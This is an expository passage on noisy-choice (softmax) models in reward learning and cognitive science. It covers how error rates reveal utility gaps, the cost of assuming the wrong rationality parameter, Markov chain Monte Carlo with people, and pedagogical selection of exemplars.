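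Errors in the same direction don't average out. In Xing's model of pairwise choice, the log odds of picking one answer over another are βd + η, where d is the utility gap between them and η is a default, such as a habit of picking whichever answer appears first. Suppose β is 1, the better answer is better by 1, and the default shifts the log odds by 1.5 towards the worse answer. The chooser will then pick the better answer only 38% of the time. As a learner who ignores the default sees more picks, it will become more confident that the worse answer is better.

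### What the errors reveal

Someone who always picks the better of two drafts reveals which one it is, but would pick the same way whether the gap was 0.1 or 100. A softmax chooser with β = 1 picks the better draft 52% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second. So the error rate measures the gap:

U(x) − U(y) = (1/β) log(P(x)/P(y))

When a choice involves risk, it matters how much better one outcome is than another. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a robot can take a safe option worth 0 or gamble on an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 10. A perfect chooser who compares the three outcomes ranks the prize above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether the prize is worth 1 or 1,000. The learner therefore can't work out from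 these rankings whether to gamble.

A softmax chooser's errors can show whether the prize is worth more than 10, even if the learner doesn't know β. It is worth more than 10 exactly when the chooser picks it over the safe option more reliably than they pick the safe option over the loss. Perfect choices could also show this, but only if the learner could ask about the gamble itself and not just its outcomes.

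Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what a learner could infer from unlimited data. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) recounts their result for softmax comparisons. If the learner knows the choice probabilities for every pair of courses of action, it knows the total reward of each one up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect which is best, so the learner can find the best way to act. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, construct cases in which a softmax chooser's probabilities reveal the reward completely, while a perfect chooser's reveal nothing about it. These results all assume that the learner knows the choice probabilities, but in practice it sees only individual choices.

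How many picks it takes depends on how much each one reveals about the gap d. Let q be the probability of picking the better option, which is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). The usual measure is Fisher information, I. After n independent picks, the typical error in the best estimate of d is about 1/√(nI). Fisher information is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood. The slope is β(1 − q) for a correct pick and −βq for a mistake, so

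I = qβ²(1 − q)² + (1 − q)β²q² = β²q(1 − q)

For a fixed β, this is largest when q is ½, so a pick between near-equals says most about the gap in absolute terms. But being wrong by 0.5 matters much more when the gap is 0.5 than when it is 10. To judge accuracy relative to the size of the gap, multiply I by d² and write x for βd:

d²I = x²q(1 − q)

Let x = βd, and let q be the probability that the chooser picks the better option. The quantity x²q(1 − q) is small when x is near zero, because the picks are almost random, and small again when x is large, because there are almost no errors to count. Setting the slope of its logarithm to zero gives 2/x = 2q − 1, so it peaks at x ≈ 2.4, where the chooser is right about 92% of the time. For a fixed gap d, choices therefore give the most information about the gap when β is about 2.4/d.

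This table shows roughly how many picks it takes to measure a gap to within 10% of its size.

| β × gap | Chooser is right | Picks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

A learner usually can't change how noisy the chooser is, but it can choose which exemplars to compare. Suppose β is 1 and two exemplars differ in value by 10. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 1 takes about 22,000 picks if the two are compared directly. If the learner can find three exemplars spaced evenly between them, it can measure the four gaps of 2.5 and add them up, which takes about 230 picks in total for the same accuracy. A spacing of about 2.4/β needs the fewest picks, but the learner has to know roughly where the exemplars lie to choose ones that far apart.

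Noise hurts the learner only when the goal is to find out which option is better. Xing proves that the number of picks this requires grows at least as fast as 1/(βd)² when β or the gap d is small. If βd is 0.1, the learner needs about 1,100 picks for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If βd is 2.4, the majority of three picks is right 98% of the time.

A single choice between two options carries almost no information about the size of the gap between them. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. On average, a choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, where 1 bit would settle the question, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Repeated choices could reveal an error rate, which a single choice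 can't, but the error rate would give only the gap multiplied by β, the strength with which choices follow the gap. That strength differed sixfold between participants. A learner who also recorded response times could infer more about the size of the gap, because they carried 0.035 bits about it per judgement. Response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps.

### Behaviour as choice

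Jeon and colleagues apply the same calculation to demonstrations, off switches and the other behaviour they treat as choices. The learner needs a set of candidates, stated or implied, and a way to translate each one into something that has a utility. Jeon and colleagues call this translation a "grounding". For a robot, it usually turns what a person does into a movement the robot could make.

| What the person does | Candidates | What a candidate means for the robot |
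|---|---|---|
| Compares two movements | Those two movements | The movement itself |
| Demonstrates a movement | Every movement they could have made | The movement itself |
| Pushes the robot to correct it | Every push they could have given | The planned movement, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Stopping where it is or finishing the plan |

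Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug, and the learner thinks finishing the plan is equally likely to be worth 3 more or 3 less than stopping. With β = 1, if the person presses the off switch, the odds become about 20 to 1 that the plan was bad. If the person does nothing, the odds become about 20 to 1 that it was good. This second inference holds only if the person was watching, because otherwise they weren't choosing whether to stop the robot.

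The options available to a person determine what the learner can infer from their choice. In one of the paper's illustrations, a person compares a path across a rug with a path around it. Both paths end at the robot's goal, so the learner finds out about the rug but not the goal. If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, the learner finds out about both, because the person could also have demonstrated a path that never reached the goal.

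A learner can also draw inferences from the instructions a speaker didn't choose. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The robot can infer that the speaker probably wanted something else only if it counts "Stand still" among the instructions the speaker could have given.

A learner that can ask for different kinds of feedback can work out which kind would be most informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated this in small grid worlds, where a program had to learn the value of each colour of square. Demonstrations were most useful at first, when the program had little information, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning. But the simulation treated every answer as a perfect choice, so it left out the noise that makes demonstrations from large sets unreliable.

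Even when choices are noisy, whether a free pick from the whole set is more informative than a comparison between two exemplars can depend on what the learner already knows. Suppose one exemplar out of 101 is worth 3, the rest are worth 0, and β is 1. If the learner doesn't know which exemplar is good, a free pick raises the chosen exemplar's probability from 1% to 17%, while a comparison between two random exemplars would probably involve two worthless ones. Once the learner has narrowed the possibilities to two, a free pick lands on neither of them 82% of the time and so doesn't help distinguish them, while a comparison between them always gives 20-to-1 evidence for the one chosen. At β = 3, though, a free pick finds the good exemplar nearly 99% of the time, so the comparison has much less of an advantage. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) constructs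 an environment in which changing a few settings reverses which kind of feedback is more informative, so the order that Jeon and colleagues found isn't a general rule.

A learner can also infer something from the kind of feedback a person chooses to give. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it probably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice of feedback a "meta-choice" and apply the softmax rule to it as well.

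### Sampling a category from someone's mind

Psychologists use softmax choices to find out what people have in mind when they think of a category, such as shapes that look like a giraffe. Asking people to rate random shapes would waste most of the questions, because hardly any random shape looks like a giraffe. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), Sanborn and Griffiths instead let each answer determine the next question. A computer shows a shape and an altered version of it, and asks which is the giraffe. It then shows the chosen shape with a new alteration and asks again.

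The sequence of chosen shapes is a Markov chain, meaning each step depends only on the current shape. Statisticians often run such chains on computers to draw samples from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. Normally the computer uses a formula for the distribution to decide whether to accept each proposal. Here the formula is unknown, so the person's choices determine which proposals are accepted.

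In the long run, the chain visits each shape x with a probability π(x) proportional to exp(βU(x)), where U(x) is how well x fits the category. To see why, suppose the visits already have these probabilities. The probability that the chain is at x and moves to y is

π(x) × (chance of proposing y) × π(y)/(π(x) + π(y))

The last factor is the softmax rule for two options. If the computer is as likely to propose y from x as x from y, the whole expression stays the same when x and y are swapped. Moves in the two directions therefore balance, and the probabilities don't change. A chain that starts with different probabilities approaches these over time, as long as it can reach every shape.

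For drafts worth 3, 2 and 0 at β = 1, the chain spends 71%, 26% and 4% of its time on them, matching the softmax probabilities for a choice among all three. The person compares only two exemplars at a time, but the chain behaves like a softmax choice from the entire set, even if the set has billions of members. The person might not follow softmax when choosing directly from a large set. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, cite evidence that the softmax rule fits choices between two options but doesn't seem to extend to more, though their method needs it only for two.

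Sanborn and Griffiths describe a category as a probability distribution p(x) over exemplars. If people pick in proportion to p(x), which is softmax with U(x) = log p(x) and β = 1, the chain samples from the category. With any other β, it samples from p(x) raised to the power β. A β above 1 overrepresents the most typical exemplars, and a β below 1 shrinks the differences between exemplars. Doubling β for the three drafts changes their shares to 88%, 12% and 0.2%. If the category follows a normal curve, quadrupling β halves its apparent spread without moving its centre. A perfect chooser would never move to a worse exemplar, so the chain would climb to a peak and stay at one typical giraffe, without showing how much giraffes can vary.

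To test the method, Sanborn and Griffiths first taught participants to tell farmed fish from ocean fish by their height on a screen. The heights of the farmed fish followed a normal distribution chosen by the researchers, with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm, depending on the group. Participants then chose which of two fish came from the farm, in three interleaved chains with different starting heights. The chains recovered the means well. People who had learned the wider category also produced wider samples, but the spreads tended to be too large. Either the participants couldn't judge heights precisely or their β was below 1, and Sanborn and Griffiths couldn't determine which from this experiment. The analysis included 40 people and excluded eight others whose chains never crossed, which suggests those chains hadn't converged.

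The 2010 paper applies the method to categories that people already had. Eight people each made 999 choices for each of four animals (giraffes, horses, cats and dogs) among stick figures with nine adjustable features, such as neck length and tail angle. Each animal occupied between 0.002% and 0.006% of the possible figures, so ratings of random figures would have been nearly useless. Another 80 people compared the average figure for each animal with the average from a task in which participants had sorted random figures into the four animals. They preferred the average from the chains 99% of the time for giraffes, 73% for horses and 69% for dogs, but only 25% for cats. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the sorting task had used a much narrower range of figures. The chains were also slow. People chose the proposed figure only 14% to 31% of the time, and the researchers discarded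 the first 250 steps of every chain.

Later versions aim to get more information from each question. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) replaces the choice between two exemplars with a slider that changes one feature at a time. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Hsu, Martin and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to large databases of words and pictures, whose items can't be varied with a slider.

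*PriorProbe* (Yan, Chater and Sanborn, 2026) studies how individuals read facial expressions. Participants alternate between picking the face that better shows an emotion and picking the emotion that better describes a face. The researchers use these choices to estimate how strongly each person expects each emotion before seeing a face. Adding this estimate to a neural network made it better at predicting how that person would judge ambiguous faces, without making it worse at recognising clear expressions.

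The chooser can also be an AI model. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) had GPT-4 choose which of two colours better matched an object. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) applied the method to four models that can interpret images, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model saw two generated pictures that differed in one feature and chose the one that better fit a description, such as "trustworthy" or "expensive". The researchers had considered having the models set a slider instead, but the models tended to move it back and forth in tiny steps. Across 23 descriptions and more than 2.5 million trials, the chains revealed both familiar biases and some that direct questions had not revealed.

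Cherep and colleagues assume the models follow the Bradley–Terry rule and fold each model's β into its utilities. β doesn't change which pictures a chain visits most often, but a higher β makes the chain's pictures less varied. If two models valued every face identically, the one with the higher β would still appear to have a narrower idea of what a trustworthy face looks like.

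## What does β measure, and what if the learner assumes the wrong value?

The softmax rule uses β and utility only as a product, βU(x), so doubling every utility and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A chooser with β = 1 picks the best of three drafts with utilities 3, 2 and 0 about 71% of the time, and so does a chooser with β = 0.5 whose drafts have utilities 6, 4 and 0. A learner can't tell from any number of picks whether a chooser judges more sharply or has more at stake.

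We therefore can't say how rational a chooser is until we fix the unit of utility. Perfect choices wouldn't fix it either because, as Pitis notes, even a full set of preferences between gambles determines utility only up to an added constant and a positive multiplier.

Sometimes an outside measure can provide a common unit, as the true angles did when Xing compared participants in the experiment with tilted bars. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, instead assigns the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 by convention. Helzner used this scale to study how closely GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet follow expected utility when they sort insurance claims or bet on urns. Changing the models' sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, had a detectable effect on β in two of the four combinations of model and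 task. The results for the other two were inconclusive.

Comparing β between people is harder. Suppose Ann picks the better of two drafts at odds of 3 to 1 and Bob picks it at odds of 27 to 1. Bob's log odds are three times Ann's. If the drafts matter equally to both of them, his β is three times hers, but he may instead have the same β and care three times as much about the difference between the drafts. It is safer to compare Ann's choices in the morning with her choices in the evening, since her utilities probably haven't changed.

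### When a wrong β matters

If a learner can scale the utilities freely, assuming the wrong β changes only their scale. Suppose one draft's utility is 5 higher than another's and the true β is 0.2, so the chooser picks the better draft 73% of the time. A learner who assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 1. Every gap it infers will be a fifth of the true size, but it will still get the ranking of the drafts and the relative sizes of the gaps right. It will also choose correctly between gambles, because shrinking every utility by the same factor doesn't change which gamble has the highest average utility. The error matters only when someone weighs these utilities against something in other units, such as the effort of asking another question or the penalty, with its own β, that developers use when training a language model.

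A prior removes this freedom because it specifies which gaps are plausible. Suppose the chooser picks one draft over another four times out of five. This table gives the learner's best estimate of the gap, first with no prior and then with a normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

| Assumed β | Estimate without a prior | Estimate with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 0.29 |

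Lowering β has opposite effects in the two columns. Without a prior, the learner infers that the gap must be large for a careless chooser to still get four out of five. With the prior, the learner treats a careless chooser's picks as weak evidence, so its estimate stays near zero.

A fixed set of hypotheses also sets the scale of the utilities. In the earlier example, four picks for brevity and one for detail favour brevity by 8,100 to 1 at β = 1, but by only 6 to 1 at β = 0.2. If the true value is 0.2, such a split favours the wrong hypothesis about one time in seven, while a learner who assumes β = 1 expects that error about once in 8,100 times.

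The learner infers a preference for brevity with either value of β here, so the mistake hasn't yet changed its conclusion, but it can when there is other evidence to weigh. Suppose an editor who knows the chooser well has supplied evidence that favours detail by 20 to 1. With the right β, the learner concludes that the chooser prefers detail, by about 3 to 1, but with β = 1 it concludes that they prefer brevity, by about 400 to 1. A prior of 20 to 1 for detail would have the same effect as the editor's evidence.

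The learner can also mistake carelessness for indifference. Suppose it is deciding whether the short draft is better than the long one by 3 or by 0.6. The true gap is 3, but the chooser has β = 0.2 and so picks the short draft only 65% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 expects 95% for a gap of 3 and 65% for a gap of 0.6, so it wrongly settles on 0.6, and seeing more picks makes it more confident in that answer.

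### Guessing too high or too low

Ghosal and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used simulations to measure how much assuming the wrong β harms learning. Their choosers moved around 10-by-10 grids of coloured squares, where each colour had its own reward and one corner was the goal. The learner considered 1,000 possible reward vectors, each made of four numbers. All the vectors had the same Euclidean length, so the learner couldn't compensate for a wrong β by scaling the rewards up or down.

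The learner received five demonstrations, five comparisons or five "e-stops", in which the chooser says where along a planned route the robot should halt. One version of the learner assumed β = 1, another knew the true β, and another estimated β from 20 earlier pieces of feedback about rewards it already knew. Each version's score was its regret, which is 0 if the learner then behaves perfectly and 1 if it does no better than chance.

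When the chooser was very noisy, the version that assumed β = 1 did much worse than the other two, whose results were almost identical. When the true β was above 1, assuming β = 1 did little harm to the learner's behaviour but made its reward estimates less accurate. Estimating β also helped with some systematically biased choosers, but not all.

The asymmetry arises because a high β makes mistakes look almost impossible. If an exemplar is worse than the best one by some loss, its probability of being picked under the true hypothesis is at most exp(−β × loss). For a loss of 3, the limit is 5% at β = 1 and 0.01% at β = 3. A learner who assumes β = 3 will therefore accept almost any other hypothesis that makes the pick look sensible. A learner who assumes too low a value mostly just learns less from each pick. Suppose the true β is 1 and each pick should shift the odds between brevity and detail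 by 20 to 1. A learner who assumes 0.2 needs five more picks favoring one hypothesis than the other to reach the same odds.

Assuming too low a β can exaggerate small preferences. Suppose one draft is better by 0.1 and a perfect chooser always picks it. If the learner assumes β = 1, a gap of 3 makes those picks much more likely than the true gap does. This contradicts Ghosal and colleagues' stronger claim that if the chooser is perfect, the true reward is always among the best explanations of the choices, whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof overlooks the denominator of the softmax rule. The simulations suggest that assuming too low a β usually does little harm, but they don't show that it never does any.

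Bajgar and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on their program for learning a distribution over rewards. They tried every pairing of assumed and true β from four values, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. With few demonstrations, the program did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one, and overall, assuming a value slightly too low was better than assuming one too high. Their score was the difference between the demonstrator's probability of taking the best action and the program's. The assumed β presumably affects the program's probability directly, so this result supports the one from the coloured grids but doesn't quite replicate it. In their main experiments, the program used the true β, which a learner observing real people wouldn't know.

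The study by Ghosal and colleagues also included seven human participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of rewards, which were shown on screen. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having participants steer with arrow keys at six steps a second, with a marker that kept sliding if they hesitated. The comparisons had no time limit, and participants answered them almost perfectly.

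The learner estimated β from four sets of rewards and then tried to infer the fifth. Using the estimated β instead of assuming β = 1 reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34). The improvement was clearest when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these p-values are too low if the test treated the trials as independent.

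### Which question to ask

When a learner chooses its own questions, β affects both which question it chooses and how it interprets the answer. In one simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, the learner assumed β was 1 for every type of feedback, while the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for e-stops and 10 for comparisons. Correcting β mattered more for choosing questions than for interpreting answers, because the learner underestimated how reliable comparisons were, which does little harm once it has the answer. In another simulation, the learner assumed 10, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for e-stops. Correcting β then mattered more for interpreting answers, because the learner treated every answer as more reliable than it was.

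Even when β was the same for both, the learner in the grids learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations if β was low, and less if it was high. The researchers built a small example to explain this. In it, the chooser has a strong view about one aspect of a draft, such as its length, tone or layout, and the learner doesn't know which aspect or which view. Each aspect has two extreme drafts and many mild ones, which reveal little if picked. A comparison between a very short draft and a very long one leaves out the mild drafts, but it is wasted if the chooser only cares about tone.

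Comparisons therefore do best when there are many mild drafts and few aspects. With only one aspect, they beat demonstrations at every β. In the plotted case, comparisons did better below a β of about 1, and demonstrations did better above it.

### Estimating β

The most direct method is calibration, in which the chooser performs a task where the learner already knows the utilities. If two options differ by d and the chooser picks the better one a fraction q of the time, the estimate is

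β = (1/d) log(q/(1 − q))

Someone who chooses correctly 90 times out of 100 when the gap is 2 has a β of about 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.17. The gap should be wide enough for the choices to differ from coin tosses but narrow enough for the chooser to make some mistakes. If they make none, the estimate is finite only with a prior, as Helzner points out.

In the grid simulations, 20 pieces of feedback were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05. Estimating β for real people is harder because, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, their method assumes a researcher can get someone to adopt a chosen reward function. If a participant collects points knowing that red squares are worth 5, their β measures how well they plan a route and add up a score. They may be much better or worse at judging which of two essays they prefer. This β is also a rate per point, so to use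 it for essays the learner must know how many points a better essay is worth.

The learner could instead estimate β and the utilities together from ordinary choices, as long as something else, such as a prior, fixes the unit of utility. If several people have the same utilities and judge the same pairs, the learner can work out how their values of β compare, but not the values themselves.

Even with the unit fixed, a chooser's beliefs and utilities can be hard to separate. Helzner simulated choices that depended on β, on the chooser's beliefs about what would happen and on the utilities of the outcomes. The choices determined β quite precisely but gave little information about the beliefs or the utilities, because a change in one could make up for a change in the other. Adding choices with known odds, which beliefs don't affect, narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%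 at a realistic sample size, although in theory it should solve the problem.

### Different people, questions and times

A single β describes a group poorly. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, designed a learner that knows each person's β in advance. Before each comparison, it calculates for each person how accurate its estimate of the utilities would be, on average, after hearing that person's answer. It then asks whoever would improve the estimate most. The researchers proved that the learner eventually finds the true utilities, and found that it did better than one that always asked the most reliable person.

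The most helpful person to ask is often one who makes mistakes, because their errors reveal how much better one draft is than another. If the learner only wants to know which draft is better, it should still ask the most reliable person. Barnett and colleagues also assume that everyone has the same utilities, so someone with unusual tastes looks like someone with a low β, and the learner will discount their choices for disagreeing with other people's.

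β can also vary with the question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four specialists, each with a high β for some movements of a simulated robot and a low β for others. They used the specialists' comparisons to train PEBBLE, a leading learning method at the time, on two tasks. This table gives the average final score over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

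| Who answers each question | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random specialist | 396 (338) | 259 (186) |
| The specialist with the highest β | 756 (334) | 890 (95) |

The improvement in walking is far too large to be chance, but the five runs varied enough that the improvement in balancing could be. Some questions compared movements from different specialities, so nobody had a high β for them. Asking mainly about similar movements avoided this and raised the walking score to 950, but it lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because comparisons between similar movements are often uninformative. In these tests, the program that picked the specialist knew every β exactly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say this wouldn't be feasible with real people, and that their early attempts to estimate expertise suggest that doing so is difficult.

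To measure utilities, the learner needs some restriction on how β varies, such as the same β for all questions on one topic. If every question had its own unknown β, a 73% success rate could mean a utility gap of 1 at β = 1 or a gap of 10 at β = 0.1. The learner could still tell which option was better, but not by how much.

A hard question doesn't always make people choose more randomly. Offered a sweeping rewrite of their code, programmers may reject it because they can't check it, whereas a low β would make them accept it about half the time. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this by subtracting a penalty for difficulty from the value of a proposal. The log odds of acceptance are

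β(gain − ρ × difficulty)

where ρ is how much difficulty puts this person off. β still measures how decisively they respond.

A rejection can mean that the proposal was poor or that it was too hard to check, so an assistant has to learn ρ as well as the person's preferences. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the proposal that reveals the most about ρ is one the person will probably reject. In their illustration, a proposal's gain equals its distance from the current version, its difficulty is the square of that distance, β is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The probability of acceptance falls to 50% at a distance of 2, but the most informative distance is about 3, where the probability is only 17%. An assistant that makes only proposals it expects the person to accept will therefore be slow to learn how much they are willing to check.

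People also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries out genres of film before finding that they like thrillers best. The researchers keep β fixed and let the viewer's estimates of the utilities improve over time. The early picks then result from mistaken beliefs, which may all err in the same direction, whereas a model in which β rose over time would describe those picks as random.

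The observer can still recover the utilities if the viewer's estimates improve fast enough for their average error to approach zero. When circumstances don't change, a simple method is to find the utilities whose softmax probabilities match how often the viewer has picked each genre so far. This works because the early mistakes become a shrinking share of the total. The observer needs to know β to use this method, since the frequencies alone give only the product of β and the utilities.

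Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider the case where the observer knows only that the viewer's average loss per film shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes that the viewer's latest pick is the best genre does nearly as well as the viewer. But no method is guaranteed to find out how much better one genre is than another, because the viewer may stop making the mistakes that would reveal the difference.

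### Choices between gambles

Comparing β is especially hard when people choose between gambles, because their attitude to risk changes the utility gaps. Helzner recounts two warnings from economists. Wilcox argued in 2011 that values of β from different decisions aren't comparable unless the decisions use the same utility scale. Apesteguia and Ballester showed in 2018 that, if β is fixed, the choice probabilities may not rank people by how cautious they are.

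Suppose someone can choose between $1 for certain and an even chance of $3 or nothing. Let the utility of x dollars be (1 − exp(−ax))/a, a common formula in which a higher a means more aversion to risk. As a approaches zero, the utility approaches x. This table shows what a softmax chooser with β = 10 does.

| Risk aversion, a | Utility of the safe dollar minus the gamble's | Chance of gambling |
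|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 99% |
| 0.53 | 0.025 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 20 | 0.025 | 44% |

Beyond a certain level of caution, more cautious people gamble more often. At a = 20, $3 is worth hardly more than $1, and all the utilities are so small that a chooser with β = 10 picks almost at random. So a learner who sees someone gamble 44% of the time can't tell whether that person is slightly or extremely cautious.

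To fix this, Wilcox rescales the utilities in each decision so that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0. In this example, the safe dollar's advantage then rises steadily with a. But the odds of choosing one option over another now depend on the range of outcomes available. Adding a lottery ticket with a $1,000 prize would shrink the gap between the original options and make the choice between them more random, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Helzner avoids the problem by using the same outcomes throughout each experiment, and doesn't compare β between experiments with different outcomes.

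### Testing learners on imperfect choosers

Early methods for learning from comparisons often had only perfect simulated choosers as tests. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark with six kinds of chooser, who compare short clips of simulated robots walking or handling objects:

- one who always picks the better clip
- a softmax chooser with β = 1
- one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however large the gap
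- one who gives more weight to the end of each clip
- one who declines to answer when both clips are bad
- one who calls close pairs equal.

The researchers tested PEBBLE and an older method on four tasks. Both methods did fairly well with choosers who never gave a wrong answer, including those who skipped questions or declared ties, but often did badly with the softmax chooser and with the one who was wrong 10% of the time. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, choosers who skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the one who always picked a winner. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips makes a trivial difference look like a real preference.

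β = 1 needn't mean the same reliability in all four tasks, because the rewards come in different units and a longer clip adds up more of them. A drop in performance from one task to another may therefore reflect a noisier chooser and not a harder task. On the learner's side, the scale mattered less. PEBBLE's network could produce rewards only within a fixed range, so they came out on a different scale from the true ones, but in the examples that Lee and colleagues plotted they rose and fell at roughly the right times.

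Daniels-Koch and Freedman built their four specialists on this benchmark. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the simulations from comparisons to demonstrations and corrections, with trained programs acting as the experts. The experts usually did better than the learner, but their scores varied widely with the starting position. From a very bad start, an expert might only be able to recover. A learner that estimated β from the score alone would mistake this expert for a careless one, so it has to compare each demonstration with what was possible from the same start.

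## What changes when the chooser picks exemplars to teach?

Someone who loves trout but likes any fish will order trout for dinner. If they are showing a new cook what to buy, ordering trout every time is a poor lesson, because the cook may conclude that they like nothing else. A chooser who knows that someone is learning from the picks therefore has a reason to pass over a favourite for a more informative exemplar. A learner who assumes the chooser is teaching can infer more from each pick, but only if that assumption is correct.

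### A softmax teacher

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who has a concept h in mind and shows the learner an exemplar d. The teacher's probability of picking d is proportional to how strongly the learner will then believe in h, raised to a power α:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

Since p^α equals exp(α log p), this is the softmax choice rule with the logarithm of the learner's belief as the utility and α in place of β. Because the utility is a logarithm, raising the learner's belief from 1% to 2% adds as much utility as raising it from 50% to 100%. Even at α = 0, the teacher picks only from exemplars that fit the concept.

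The learner applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's choice probabilities as the likelihood. This makes the model circular, since the teacher's choice depends on what the learner will believe, and the learner's beliefs depend on how the teacher chooses. Shafto and colleagues start with a literal learner, who checks only whether an exemplar fits each concept, and then compute the teacher's probabilities and the learner's beliefs in turn.

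Suppose concept A contains only item 1, concept B contains items 1 and 2, and the learner initially thinks the two concepts equally likely. A literal learner who sees item 1 stays at 50–50, because it fits both concepts, while one who sees item 2 is sure of B. A teacher of A has to show item 1. For a teacher of B at α = 1, item 1 has a weight of ½ and item 2 a weight of 1, so the teacher shows item 1 a third of the time. A learner who expects this teacher and sees item 1 gives A a probability of 1/(1 + ⅓), or 75%, because a teacher of B would probably have shown item 2. At α = 2 the weights are ¼ and 1, so the teacher of B shows item 1 a fifth of the time and the learner gives A a probability of 83%.

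A teacher of B who knows that this learner takes item 1 as a hint of A will show it even less often. At α = 1, the probability of showing it falls from 1/3 to 1/5, 1/7 and 1/9 over successive rounds, and the learner's belief in A rises from 75% to 83%, 88% and 90%. If the rounds continue, that belief approaches certainty, so a mild preference for helpful exemplars becomes a firm convention. Shafto and colleagues continue until the probabilities settle, with α fixed at 1. They claim only that people's choices match the result, not that people go through these steps in their heads.

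The outcome depends on what the first learner assumes. If the learner assumes that someone drew the exemplar at random from the concept, item 1 already favours A by 2 to 1, and one round of teaching raises the probability of A to 80%. Other concepts allow more than one outcome. If two concepts both contain items 1 and 2, a teacher and learner could agree that item 1 stands for one concept and item 2 for the other. This satisfies both of their equations, but a newcomer would have no way to work it out. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, found something similar with neural networks. When they trained a teacher and a student network together to communicate rectangles by showing points, the pair developed a code that made no sense to people. When they trained the student on random points first and then trained the teacher to suit it, the teacher showed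 points near opposite corners.

### The exemplars people show

People also choose corners when they teach. In the first of three experiments by Shafto and colleagues, with 73 students, those playing the teacher saw a rectangle on a screen and clicked on points to help someone else find it. The computer marked each point as inside or outside the rectangle. On trials with two points, after adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were near the edge, as the model predicts. Students who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners. A comparison group didn't, but its members had picked the points themselves, so the groups differed in more than their belief about a teacher.

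The second experiment isolated the effect of believing that a teacher chose the examples. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 lines, between 8 and 22 mm long, and picked three to teach someone how the lengths varied. Random draws would mostly produce three medium lines. The teaching model predicts one short, one medium and one long, and nearly half the students chose that combination. Another 84 people then saw three lines and judged whether lines of other lengths belonged with them. The researchers varied both how the three lines were chosen and what they told people about the choice. Those who believed that a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths, however the lines had actually been chosen. This makes sense if they expected a teacher to show the extremes.

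In the third experiment, 86 students worked with three variables, some of which could switch others on. Teachers picked two variables to switch on, one at a time, to show a learner how all three were connected. Correlations between the model's predictions and the teachers' choices ranged from 0.94 to 0.97, although each covers only six possible pairs.

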